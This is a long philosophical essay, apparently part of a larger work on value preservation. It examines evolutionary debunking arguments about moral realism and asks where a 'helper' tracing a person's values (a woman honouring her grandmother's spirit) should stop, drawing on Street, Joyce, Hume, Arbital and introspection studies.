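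One response is to admit that knowledge sometimes depends on luck. Srinivasan imagines that you have a friend, Robert, whose judgement you trust as much as your own, and who turns out to think that homosexuality is immoral. You argue for some time, but neither of you persuades the other. It seems reasonable to keep your own view and conclude that something, perhaps a bigoted home, has distorted Robert's judgement. But your only reason to think that his upbringing misled him, rather than that yours misled you, is that homosexuality is not immoral. You therefore have to regard yourself as lucky in your upbringing. Srinivasan has some sympathy with this position but worries that it can lead people to say unsavoury things, for example that Westerners or trained philosophers have a better way of forming beliefs than everyone else.

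Whether or not she has been lucky, the woman can ask how she would defend her conviction to someone who grew up without it. If her only defence is that the dead will be angry, the conviction has no more support than the belief in spirits. If she can appeal to promises, she has a reason that doesn't depend on spirits, and the other person can point out any flaws in it.

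## Do evolutionary explanations show that values are mistaken?

The woman with the bowl can defend her duty to the dead by saying that people should keep their promises. A critic may then ask why she thinks promises matter. Perhaps ancestors who kept their promises got more help in return and so left more children. If so, people would care about promises whether or not promises bind anyone. The critic can give a similar explanation for whatever reason she offers next.

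An evolutionary debunking argument concludes that a belief about value loses its justification because natural selection produced it regardless of whether it was true. If such an argument works against every belief about value, the woman has no way to answer the critic, and fitness may seem to be the only standard left.

### Street's dilemma

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) sets out the best-known argument of this sort. It argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about value are stance-independent, meaning they would hold whatever anyone's attitudes were, even after reflection. According to a realist, cruelty would be wrong even if everyone who thought carefully about it approved.

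The argument begins with evidence that selection shaped people's values. A creature that saw danger to itself as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. Across cultures and periods, people tend to judge that survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return kindnesses. They could in principle believe the reverse, for example that a kindness is a reason to harm whoever did it, but hardly anyone does. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

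Street thinks people inherit wordless pulls towards some responses, like whatever moves a bird to feed its chicks, rather than finished judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". Culture and reflection turn these pulls into judgements and sometimes overrule them. She still expects that our considered judgements about killing children would be different too if we had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs fathered by other males. She admits that this history is partly speculation, and asks what would follow if it were roughly right.

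Realists then have to say how selection is related to the truths they believe in. If there is no relation, Street compares our situation to setting out for Bermuda in a boat and letting the wind and tides decide its course. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Because the number of possible sets of values is enormous, she thinks ours would almost certainly be mostly wrong.

If selection gave people mostly mistaken values, they could not rely on reflection to correct them. Street accepts that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but people reflect on a value by comparing it with their other values, which selection also influenced. Making mistaken values consistent with each other would not make them right. For example, someone who doubts that they should favour their own children may test the idea against their sense of fairness, but then they need a reason to trust their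 sense of fairness.

The realist's other option is to say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth about value. Derek Parfit suggested that selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with others. She prefers what she calls the adaptive link account. On this account, the judgement "I should care for my child" helped our ancestors by getting them to care for their children, whether or not it was true, much as a reflex helps by getting a hand off a hot surface.

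Street thinks the adaptive link account is clearly better because it explains the same facts without assuming independent truths about value. It also makes clear why the judgements were useful. An animal that fails to notice a fire or a predator may die, but an independent moral truth poses no such physical danger. The account can also explain judgements that many people now reject, such as the idea that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group. A defender of the tracking account can hardly say that people came to think this because it is true.

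A realist might reply that selection did not favour anyone for doing astrophysics either, yet people can do it using general abilities that helped their ancestors understand their surroundings, and perhaps they grasp truths about value in a similar way. Street answers that a capacity to find such truths would have to be intricate and specialised, and that it is no more likely than the human eye to have appeared as a side effect of something unrelated. If it developed from a simpler ability to grasp value, the realist has to explain that ability, again by either luck or tracking.

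Some realists hold that facts about value are natural facts, as water is H₂O. If value were whatever promotes fitness, selection would have tracked it very well. This is an easy defence of tracking, and it matters for the woman with the bowl. Street's general reply to such realists covers this case. To find out which natural facts are the valuable ones, we have to rely on judgements we already make, such as that Hitler was depraved, and selection influenced those judgements too. If we do rely on them, they count against equating value with fitness, since few people judge that a man who has forgotten his thirty children leads a better life than a man who raises two.

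Street concedes that any good scientific explanation of our values, evolutionary or not, would raise the same dilemma if it covered enough of them without mentioning their truth. Hopster (2018) nevertheless argues in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* that the evolutionary details matter, partly because some realists try to escape the dilemma by denying that evolution explains the moral judgements we endorse.

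### Two pills

Richard Joyce independently developed a similar argument, which he illustrates with a pill. In his example, you believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Then you discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this, and that another pill makes people believe he won. Joyce thinks you should no longer trust your belief, but you shouldn't start believing that Napoleon won either. If there were an antidote that left you undecided, you should take it and then look for evidence.

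Joyce thinks that the evolutionary origin of our moral beliefs leaves us with no grounds for thinking them true or false. He points out, as Kahane reports, that scientists can explain how humans acquired a moral sense without assuming that anything was actually right or wrong in the ancestral environment. He also thinks that moral claims are meant to state stance-independent truths, so he accepts that our moral beliefs are unjustified and suggests that people might keep morality as a useful fiction. Street finds it far-fetched that most of our values are mistaken, and gives up realism instead.

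In the Waterloo case, you could check your belief against a history book. If Street is right about reflection, we have no similar independent check on our ethical beliefs, because evolution has also shaped the values of anyone who might provide one.

Joyce's conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that, if realism were true, most of our values would be wrong. An evolutionary explanation, like the explanation of the Ouija board, can remove the evidence for a belief without providing any evidence against it. Street argues for the stronger claim by pointing to the vast number of possible values, but this argument works only if the true values could be almost anything.

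### Guilty until proven innocent?

Critics object that the argument proves too much. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova distinguishes two principles a debunker might use. One is that you may keep a belief only if you have good reason to think it is true, and the other is that you must give up a belief if you have good reason to think it is mistaken.

A debunker who uses the first principle needs a strict standard for what counts as a good reason. Otherwise a realist could say that pain is bad, that selection led us to believe this, and that selection therefore led us to the truth. Vavova quotes Street's answer that such replies are "trivially question-begging", since they assume some of the beliefs in question. But nobody can meet this standard for their senses. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we had to set aside everything we had learned from all our senses, we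 would have nothing left to check them with. We would also have to set aside the theory of evolution. So the first principle leads to doubts about everything, and those doubts don't depend on evolution.

Under the second principle, the debunker has to show that selection probably led us astray. To do this, she must claim that the beliefs that helped our ancestors differ from the true ones. Vavova finds this plausible and gives the example of suspicion toward people who look different, which may have been useful even though it is wrong to discriminate by race. But this example relies on a moral belief. If we have to set aside all our moral beliefs, morality could be about anything, and we cannot tell how far the useful beliefs are from the true ones. If we may keep some, we can keep the belief that pain is bad, and then selection seems to have led us to at least one important truth.

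The difficulty is greater for a debunker who also targets beliefs about what we have reason to *believe*, as Street does in later work. Our ancestors were more likely to survive if they treated the fact that previous tigers had eaten meat as a reason to expect the next one to do so. If this evolutionary history discredits our judgements about evidence, it also discredits the judgement that the history is evidence of anything.

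Street's remarks about fires and predators give her part of an answer. Good eyesight helped our ancestors because there really were predators to see, so we have to refer to the things people see to explain why they trust their eyes. But we can explain why people value their children without assuming that children are valuable. This is a reason to treat the two kinds of belief differently, and it doesn't require anyone to prove from scratch that their eyes work. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, draw the same contrast with arithmetic. Ancestors who got their sums wrong would have been worse off, but holding only true moral principles gave no similar advantage.

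*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if people came to hold some moral beliefs by recognising good reasons for them, a purely causal history of those beliefs leaves out part of the explanation, as it would for mathematical beliefs reached by competent reasoning. People may have formed some moral beliefs this way, but a debunker can reply that we can explain why the beliefs are common without assuming that anyone recognised good reasons for them.

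So the sweeping argument has some force against realists. It removes one reason for confidence, namely that such strong and widespread convictions must be responses to something real. But Vavova's objection still seems to block the further conclusion that most of our values are wrong, because drawing it requires some idea of what the true values are like. In *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, Katzke defends Street against her critics but counts the charge that her argument leads to scepticism about everything among their most compelling objections.

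### If pleasure is good

Some realists accept that the truth about value had no influence on natural selection but argue that a third fact connects that truth to the values selection favoured. David Enoch's version assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures that valued their own survival, so on that assumption it pushed them towards a true belief.

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune argues from pleasure and pain. Selection led people to take pleasure in nourishing food and in their children's welfare, and they came to value these things because they were pleasant. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then most of what people came to value in this way is good. On this account, selection explains why a meal is pleasant, but pleasant meals are worth having independently of selection.

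Suppose that pleasure is not usually good, or that pain is not usually bad. If pain isn't usually bad, people are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic. Skarsaune points out that a great many of our values would then be mistaken whatever their history, so it is no objection to realism that it implies they are mistaken.

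This reply works for only some values. Skarsaune argues that selection influenced us most strongly through pleasure and pain, and that people have rejected other inherited tendencies, such as answering harm with harm, which Christian ethics condemns. But the woman's sense that she owes her grandmother something may have little to do with pleasure, in which case the argument doesn't support it. The argument is also no use to anyone who wasn't already sure that pleasure is good.

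Street anticipates an appeal to pain and argues that it fails because pain involves an attitude. Suppose a patient with a broken leg takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. If it is still pain, it is hard to see why he has any reason to get rid of it for its own sake. If it stopped being pain when he stopped minding it, its badness depended on his minding it.

Skarsaune replies that Street conflates several states of mind. Disliking a sensation, or feeling an urge to stop it, is different from believing that it is bad or that one has a reason to stop it. A dog with a burnt paw presumably dislikes the feeling without having any beliefs about reasons. Realists such as Parfit accept that pain depends on dislike and deny only that its badness depends on anyone's *judging* it to be bad. So the two sides mostly agree about the patient, but they still disagree about why it is bad to have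 sensations that one dislikes. Skarsaune's realist thinks it is simply true that having them is bad, while Street thinks this too depends on what creatures value.

### Value that depends on attitudes

In Street's view, nothing was valuable before there was life. Creatures began to value things because those that valued certain things tended to survive, and value arose from their valuing. She doesn't commit to one exact theory, but her main example is a form of constructivism. It holds that something is a reason for a person to act if that person would judge it to be one in reflective equilibrium, the state they would reach by adjusting their judgements until they fitted each other and the facts. On this theory, breaking a leg is bad because selection led us to regard it as bad and this judgement survives comparison with everything else we value. The theory therefore explains why what is valuable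 matches what selection led us to value.

People can still be wrong about value. Suppose a man thinks foreigners' suffering matters less than his neighbours'. If he would give up this view after comparing it with his other values, he is mistaken now, even if he is sincere.

But the truth about what someone has reason to do then depends on the values they start with. A thoughtful creature descended from lions might still approve of killing another male's cubs, however long it reflected, and Street's theory has no standard independent of everyone's attitudes by which it would be mistaken. Our own values might give us good reason to stop the creature, but many people will also want to say that it is wrong about what it has reason to do. This is a serious drawback of the theory, and it explains why realists keep looking for a way out of the dilemma. The problem is less worrying for the woman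 with the bowl. She can ask how her duty to her grandmother fits with everything else she cares about, and her answer isn't undermined because selection influenced much of what she cares about.

### Debunking only some values

Other philosophers use evolutionary explanations more selectively, to settle disputes within ethics. Joshua Greene applies them to a puzzle about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but wrong to stop it by pushing someone in front of it. Greene suggests that selection gave people a horror of violence at close quarters, which is ancient, but not of indirect ways of killing that appeared only recently. Peter Singer adds that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. Both conclude that we should distrust "deontological"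 judgements like the one against pushing, which forbid some acts even when they would do the most good. They favour utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much well-being as possible.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it rational to pursue one's own good and also rational to pursue everyone's good impartially, and he found no rational way to choose when the two conflict. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) respond that selection explains why people favour themselves and their families. It does not explain why anyone would think a stranger's good matters as much as their own, since acting on that thought would usually reduce their fitness. They argue that people grasp the impartial principle through reason, a general ability that helped their ancestors in other ways.

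Vavova doubts that evolution adds anything to Greene's case. People who see no moral difference between pulling a lever and pushing a person already have grounds to distrust their different reactions, and they can discover this by reflection alone. But anyone who does see a difference, perhaps because pushing a man uses him to stop the trolley, will want to hear what is wrong with that reason.

Roger Crisp has long objected that self-interest is no easier to debunk than impartial benevolence. He repeats the objection in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025), which has the same title as the paper it discusses. Natural selection should produce creatures that care about themselves and their relatives. It should produce neither pure egoists, who think they have reason to pursue only their own good, nor impartially benevolent creatures.

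Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept that egoism does not always maximize fitness. They recall a joke by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who said he would not die for one brother but would for two, or for eight cousins. By Hamilton's way of counting, saving two brothers or eight cousins only makes up for the loss of Haldane himself, so dying would increase his fitness if it saved three brothers or nine cousins. An egoist who cared nothing for his cousins would refuse to die for any number of them. But such cases are unusual. Looking after oneself usually increases fitness, and making sacrifices for strangers usually reduces it, so Singer and de Lazari-Radek still consider egoism more suspect. They describe their argument as persuasive but not decisive.

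Crisp has since moved some way towards their conclusion. He used to think he had a reason to favour himself when choosing between two outcomes that differ only in whether he or another innocent person does better. He is now more inclined to think that evolution explains this belief away, though much of his doubt comes from philosophical arguments about whether there is any lasting self to favour. He also thinks that equally able philosophers who disagree should suspend judgement, which would apply to both sides of this dispute.

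### Can debunkers limit the damage?

Kahane asks how selective debunkers can stop their arguments from discrediting their own views. Greene is uncomfortable saying that we may ignore distant strangers because an accident of evolution left us unmoved by them. But evolution also explains why we care about other people at all, so an egoist could be just as uncomfortable making sacrifices for anyone.

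Using reason to extend our limited concern for others to everyone doesn't justify that concern if it was unjustified to begin with. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his backyard isn't special, and that if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting the grass in his own yard was pointless, so is counting the rest.

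Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, develops the objection against de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Their principle is that everyone's good matters equally, but it leaves open what anyone's good consists of. To apply it, they need a further belief, such as that suffering is bad. Selection explains this belief more easily than almost any other, because creatures that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If such an explanation discredits a mother's belief that she owes more to her own child, it also discredits her belief that the child's pain is bad, and she is left with a duty to promote everyone's good equally without knowing what that good is.

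A few views about the good life might survive, such as the view that it consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. Calling this result a victory for utilitarianism would be odd, because utilitarians have nearly always cared about happiness and suffering.

The two beliefs are hard to separate even within the evolutionary explanation. A tendency to put one's own good first would have been useless to an animal with no sense of what was good for it, so selection must have favoured the two together. Any defence of the belief about pain also seems to work for partiality. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer say that rational reflection confirms that pain is bad, parents can say that it also confirms their special duty to their children. If they simply assume that pain is bad, as a third-factor reply requires, parents can assume that they have this duty. And if de Lazari-Radek and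 Singer give up realism, the evolutionary explanation no longer discredits either belief.

Kahane seems right that an evolutionary explanation alone cannot support selective debunking. It may still add a little to doubts that people have on other grounds. Suppose someone can find no reason why distance should matter morally, but hesitates to reject the idea because nearly everyone feels that it does. If selection would have given people this feeling whether or not distance matters, its popularity is little reason to trust it. Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, allows evolutionary explanations only this role. Kahane thinks they can do more when a belief rests only on intuition.

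### What a translator should make of this

None of these arguments gives us a reason to value fitness. As Kahane stresses, a debunking argument challenges the justification for a belief about value. It does not show that the belief is false or give any reason to accept another in its place. If the woman with the bowl concluded that she had no grounds for thinking she should honour her grandmother, she would have no better grounds for thinking she should spread her genes. The belief that it is good to leave many descendants is especially easy to debunk, since it is obvious why selection might favour people who held it.

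Unlike someone who traces values back to fitness, selective debunkers grow more suspicious of a value the more obviously it helped our ancestors to reproduce. Function-based translation, carried through to the end, would keep whatever part of the woman's loyalty to her family spreads her genes. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would have her discount that part and treat her cousins' medical bills as no more important than anyone else's.

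The sweeping argument matters more to some translators than to others. Suppose a helper has to restate the woman's values now that her picture of the world no longer includes spirits. If the helper aims to preserve what she cares about, it needs to know that she is fond of her grandmother, that she hates to break a promise, and how she would weigh these once she knew the facts. It doesn't have to assume that her attitudes match any independent truth about value, so it can still do this if selection produced them without regard to such a truth. Street thinks that truths about value depend on such attitudes, but the helper doesn't need to take a view on that.

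The exception is if the woman wants to do what she *really* owes the dead, whatever she or anyone else would feel about it after reflection. That wish refers to a stance-independent truth. If Street persuades her that there are no such truths, she would conclude that this wish, like her wish to please the spirit, refers to something that doesn't exist, and she would face a second ontological crisis. The helper would then have to find out what she wants now, and she might well want to go on keeping her promises.

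A helper that aims at stance-independent truth is in a much worse position, because it has to treat people's judgements as evidence of what is really valuable. If Joyce is right, people would make the same judgements whatever was really valuable, so the helper can't rely on them. Asking more people wouldn't help, because their judgements have the same evolutionary origin. If Skarsaune is right, people's judgements about pleasure and pain are fairly reliable, but their other judgements may not be. The helper might then take great care to spare the woman pain and give little weight to her duty to her grandmother.

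If the helper could not rely on any of these judgements, it would have no justification for replacing the bowl with a family dinner, an egg donation or anything else. Kahane notes that someone in this position could not even justify carrying on as before for practical reasons, because that too requires a belief about what there is reason to do. The helper would still know much of what the woman cares about, since none of these arguments casts doubt on whether she cares about it.

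## Should the tracing stop where a person's own reasons end?

A helper can find out what the woman cares about without settling whether her values are true, so it might stop tracing where her own reasons end. It would follow a link only if she would give that link as a reason. She fills the bowl to please the spirit, and she wants to please the spirit because she feels she owes her grandmother loyalty. If the helper asks why she owes it and she has nothing to add, the tracing stops there.

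Under this rule, the tracing stops before it reaches fitness, because nobody stays loyal to a grandmother in order to spread genes. The rule also conflicts with the premise that each new answer is as worth preserving as the last, because it gives us no reason to preserve an answer that only a biologist would give.

### Exercise, health and pain

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. Hume thinks the man can never give a reason for hating pain. The man might also say that he needs his health to work, that he works for money, and that money buys pleasure. Hume calls it absurd to ask why he wants pleasure. The chain of reasons cannot go on forever, so people must want something for its own sake.

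A biologist could explain why this man hates pain, even though he can't. Pain kept his ancestors away from fire and thorns, which helped them leave descendants. But this explanation doesn't identify anything he hopes to gain by avoiding pain. We can see the difference by supposing that each link fails. If he learned that exercise did nothing for his health, he would probably stop, unless he had come to enjoy it. But if he learned that a pain warned of no injury, like the pain some people feel in a leg they have lost, he would want to be rid of it just as much.

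Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on forever and our desire would be "empty and vain". Fitness illustrates this well because the series of descendants has no last member. Suppose a man wanted children only to have grandchildren, grandchildren only to have great-grandchildren, and so on. He would never want any child for its own sake. He could avoid the regress by valuing the whole endless line for itself, but that would be a final value, and his reasons would end there.

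Aristotle was looking for one chief good. But even if every chain of reasons ends somewhere, the chains need not all end in the same place, just as roads can all end without ending in the same town. So the argument doesn't show that one thing, such as fitness or pleasure, must underlie everything a person wants.

Aristotle also says that we choose honour, pleasure, reason and every virtue both for themselves, since we would choose them even if nothing resulted from them, and for the sake of happiness. The woman might likewise keep faith with her grandmother both for its own sake and because it holds the family together. If the helper kept only the last link, it would organise a weekly dinner and disregard her loyalty to her grandmother. It should keep every link she values for itself, even if that link also leads to something else.

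### Heat and caloric fluid

The rule doesn't yet cover what the woman should do when one of her reasons rests on a mistake. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay on how values should survive new discoveries about the world, addresses this problem.

The essay begins by supposing that people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world outside to be warm, not just to feel warm in a good coat, just as they want their friends to really be happy. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles bumping into each other gives people no pleasant sense of warmth, so some might despair and say that heat doesn't exist. The essay recommends that they conclude heat was this motion all along and keep valuing it. By default, if one thing turns out to consist of another, we should feel about the second as we felt about the first.

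The argument is that our emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world in which warmth is something simple, and that it would be strange to insist that physics match this picture before we care about anything. Arbital admits that consistency alone cannot settle the matter, since someone who had lost all interest in warmth would be as consistent as someone who valued moving particles. The argument leaves people who are still confused to decide which of the two they would rather become.

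This covers things that turn out to have parts, but a spirit that doesn't exist has no parts to value instead. The essay's next example is closer to the woman's situation. Suppose people once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and developed a moral theory on which this fluid made warm things good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for whatever most resembles it, perhaps electricity, or give up on warmth altogether. But they can also go back to the feelings about warmth that they had before they formed the theory, and work out what those feelings favour in a world of moving particles. The essay calls this "rewind and rescue", and suggests the same for a believer who thought that goodness was whatever God wants. After losing their faith, they could look for the nearest thing to a God and obey that, but they would probably prefer to go back to their feelings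 from before they adopted the theory.

The nearest thing to the spirit might be a recording of the grandmother's voice, but putting the bowl in front of that would be odd. If the woman traces her reasons back, she finds that she was fond of her grandmother, came to believe that her grandmother's spirit survived, and concluded that it would like some food. Only the belief and the conclusion were mistakes, so she can drop those and keep the fondness.

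The tracing in her table shows what each thing was for. Rewinding instead means examining how she came to value it and undoing only the steps that rested on a false belief. Natural selection is not a belief, so there is nothing in it to correct, and rewinding stops long before it reaches fitness.

### Feelings we were born with

According to Arbital, we cannot rewind past inborn feelings, because we did not reason our way to them and so have no earlier position to return to. If they rely on a slightly wrong picture of the world, we can give them up or fit them to the real world as well as we can. In the essay's example, aliens are born with a sense that their Hive Queen knows everything. When they begin to doubt this, they have no older feeling to fall back on. They might decide to obey a queen who merely knows a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible.

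Babies are not born believing that all thinking beings should have rights, and people may have reached this principle partly through factual mistakes. Christian theology, for example, contributed to opposition to slavery. One argument in the essay for keeping at least some of people's explicit moral theories is that throwing away all such principles and starting again from raw feelings is as unlikely to turn out well, from our perspective, as throwing away our brains and rerunning natural selection to generate new emotions.

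The essay assumes that nobody would want such a rerun, and that seems right. The new creatures might be like Street's thoughtful lions, who approve of killing another male's cubs. They could be as good as we are at leaving descendants and yet care about almost nothing we care about. Someone who valued only fitness would not object to replacing us with them.

Arbital leaves open which explicit theories to keep. It might be reasonable to keep all those that fit the new world model without an enormous stretch, to distrust those that people reached by fragile reasoning, or to start again from feelings alone. The last option has some appeal because many people's moral theories are incoherent or cruel. But the woman would lose a good deal. If the helper discarded every belief with a mistake somewhere in its history, it might discard her belief that she owes something to the dead, even though she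 can now defend it by appealing to promises.

It is also hard to say what counts as inborn. The woman was born with a tendency to become attached to whoever looked after her, not with a fondness for this particular grandmother. A careless helper might trace the fondness back to the tendency and look for somebody else to feed her. The essay's method doesn't support this, because she made no factual mistake in becoming fond of her grandmother. And people may be glad to lose even an inborn feeling, such as a suspicion of strangers.

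### The clearest concept

Tracing could also stop at a concept with one clear translation into the new world model. One reader of Wei Dai's post advised asking why you care about something until you reach such a concept. Wei Dai replied that even an apple is hard to translate exactly. It is unclear whether an apple carved from marble or one in virtual reality would count. This ambiguity rarely matters for apples, but it does for something like pain, which people care about for itself.

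A translator needs clear concepts, but that is no reason to stop before fitness, because the concepts in the woman's chain get clearer as she approaches it. "Keeping faith with the dead" could mean many different things. "Mutual help among kin" is easier to measure, since a researcher could record loans and hours of childcare. Surviving relatives are easy to count, and the Uppsala researchers calculated a figure for the long-term fitness of thousands of Swedes. Biologists still argue about how to define fitness, but it is easier to quantify than loyalty. If the woman keeps asking until she reaches a concept that is easy to measure, she may go past everything she cares about.

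The proposal works better if we take "why do you care?" to be only about the woman's own reasons. Then she never reaches fitness, though she may not reach a clear concept either. The reader foresaw this and advised anyone left with several translations of a final value to choose between them based on what else they care about, but also thought they had probably made an error somewhere. That seems too pessimistic, because we should expect a vague value to have several translations. The woman can keep faith with her grandmother by tending her grave, keeping old promises or cooking her recipes, and she doesn't have to choose only one.

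### What genes do and what people want

The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), gives a reason other than clarity for excluding fitness. In terms he borrows from the biologist Richard Dawkins, genes are "replicators", which make copies of themselves, and organisms are the "vehicles" that carry them. Stanovich says that humans exist because they made good vehicles for copying genes, which reverses the usual assumption that people have genes so that they can reproduce. But he adds that humans can reason about their situation and choose goals of their own. A review in Prospect gives the example of people who use contraception, pursuing pleasure while frustrating the goal that sex served for their genes.

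Genes don't literally have goals, so this is close to the distinction between a selected effect and an aim.

Stanovich's book also uses a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which Overcoming Bias retells. You want to preserve your frozen body for 400 years, so you build a robot to guard it. You can't foresee all the dangers it will face, so you make it intelligent enough to find its own solutions. After 300 years, when the robot is wearing out, it meets a huge container that protects many frozen bodies. The container offers to look after yours for the last century in exchange for all the robot's remaining energy and parts. You would want the robot to accept, but if it has come to care about its own life, it has a reason to refuse. People have at least as much reason to refuse a similar bargain that would benefit their genes.

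Some people might give a reason close to fitness, such as the hope of living on through their descendants. Stanovich points out that this hope rests on a misunderstanding. A descendant's share of a person's genes halves with each generation, so by the fifth it is one thirty-second. Dawkins thought it quite probable that Elizabeth II had no genes from her ancestor William the Conqueror. Reproduction doesn't copy a person's consciousness at all. If the woman wanted children so that she herself would continue, she would have to correct that mistake and reconsider, though she might still want children.

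Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, take a less favourable view of modern goals. They argue that nothing justifies judging human rationality by methods developed for evolutionarily new problems, such as producing scientific knowledge. This may be a fair complaint about psychologists who rate our minds poorly for being bad at statistics. But a standard for judging how well a mind works doesn't give its owner a reason to change her goals. If the woman wants to do science, the fact that her ancestors didn't do it is no reason for her to give it up.

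The woman cannot use Stanovich's distinction to decide where to stop among her own goals. In a later interview, Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he adds that ideas people pick up from others can also spread without serving the people who hold them. A custom might survive mainly because it includes an instruction to teach it to one's children. He therefore thinks people need to examine their goals critically, including those they got from their culture. The woman may readily give a reason that she would reject after thinking about where it leads.

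### People who get their reasons wrong

The rule also assumes that people know their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people often do not. In one study, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

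Another of their experiments is closer to the woman's case because it concerned liking a person. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and the rest saw him act cold and intolerant. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them dislike him. But these features were essentially the same in both versions, so the dislike must have influenced the students' judgment of them. The woman's love for her grandmother might similarly lead her to remember her grandmother as kind, and then to give that kindness as the reason for her love.

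Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accept that their studies don't show that people can never report their reasons accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its psychological causes, and that introspection is about the process. A shopper could be right that she chose the last pair because it seemed softer, without knowing why it seemed softer.

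Newer evidence is more encouraging. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options differed in nine features, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The correlation for each person averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices judged the weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants probably weren't just working out their reasons from their own behaviour. But the researchers had given them a list of features to report on, and someone can know that they wanted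 a quiet street without knowing why they wanted quiet.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt studied people who stick to a moral judgement after running out of reasons for it, which he called "moral dumbfounding". In his best-known story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Many people say this is wrong because of the risk of inbreeding or emotional damage. When an interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out, some reply that they can't explain it but still know it is wrong. Edward Royzman and other critics later found that many readers don't believe that nobody will suffer, so those readers still have a reason for their judgement.

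If someone believes the assurances and still objects, inbreeding was not their real reason. But Tooby and Cosmides argue that the aversion evolved to prevent inbreeding. So people who know some biology may mistake the function of a feeling for their own reason, and a helper that believed them could follow their answers towards fitness.

The rule therefore needs two tests. The person must accept the link as a reason, even if only after someone points it out, and their choice must depend on it.

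| Proposed link | Would the person accept it as a reason? | Would they choose differently if the link failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Exercising to stay healthy | Yes | Yes |
| Condemning the siblings to prevent inbreeding | Yes | No, if they still object when there is no risk |
| Choosing stockings because they are on the right | No | Yes |
| Honouring a grandmother to spread genes | No | No |

Exercising for health is the only example that passes both tests. The shoppers' mistake shows that people can be unaware of what influences them, but it isn't evidence that they are secretly pursuing evolutionary fitness.

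Asking people for their reasons can also change what they think. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* describes experiments in which researchers secretly switched the faces that participants had chosen. Many participants didn't notice, and justified choices they had not made. Switching people's answers in a moral survey changed their attitudes, and the change lasted. If the helper asked the woman, "So what you really want is to keep the family together?", she might agree and then come to want it. Introspection training might help her give better answers, but *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* warns that people's reports can improve because they guess better about themselves rather than because they have better access to their own minds. The helper should also offer her real choices and see what she does.

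### When she has nothing more to say

If the woman says only that she wants the spirit to be pleased, a helper that follows the rule strictly will stop at something that doesn't exist and have nothing to preserve. Small children and people with advanced dementia may give no reasons, though they clearly care about things.

But people can stop giving reasons before they reach a final value. The man who hates pain has no further reason to give, while the woman may never have thought about hers. The helper could ask whether she would mind a neighbour filling the bowl, and whether she would want to feed a stranger's spirit. If she would hate the first and has no interest in the second, her relationship with her grandmother probably matters to her. The helper can also go back to the fondness she felt before she believed in the spirit, even if she never mentioned it as a reason.

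A person might care about the happiness of ghosts for its own sake, and not because the ghosts were once people they knew. The helper may then have to admit that nothing in the real world corresponds to this value. That is a drawback of stopping at the person's own reasons, but tracing the value to its evolutionary function has the opposite drawback, because it would always supply a substitute, however little the person cared about it.

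### Nothing but pleasant feelings

The woman's own reasons could also take the tracing too far. If the helper asks why she keeps her promises, she may say that she would feel terrible if she broke them. Both of Hume's chains end in pleasure or pain, and persistent questioning could lead many people to the same answer. Some people suspect that our core values are all feelings, such as feeling loved, safe or competent, and that we use our picture of the world only to get more of these feelings. If so, the woman would need only the contentment she used to get from filling the bowl, and a drug might provide it.

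Hume doesn't clearly go this far. He calls virtue an end desirable on its own account, but adds that this is for the immediate satisfaction it gives. Aristotle lists pleasure with honour, reason and virtue among the things we choose for themselves. In Arbital's example, people want the world to be warm and their friends to be happy, and would not be satisfied with a pleasant illusion of either. For a similar reason, many people would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its users any experiences they like.

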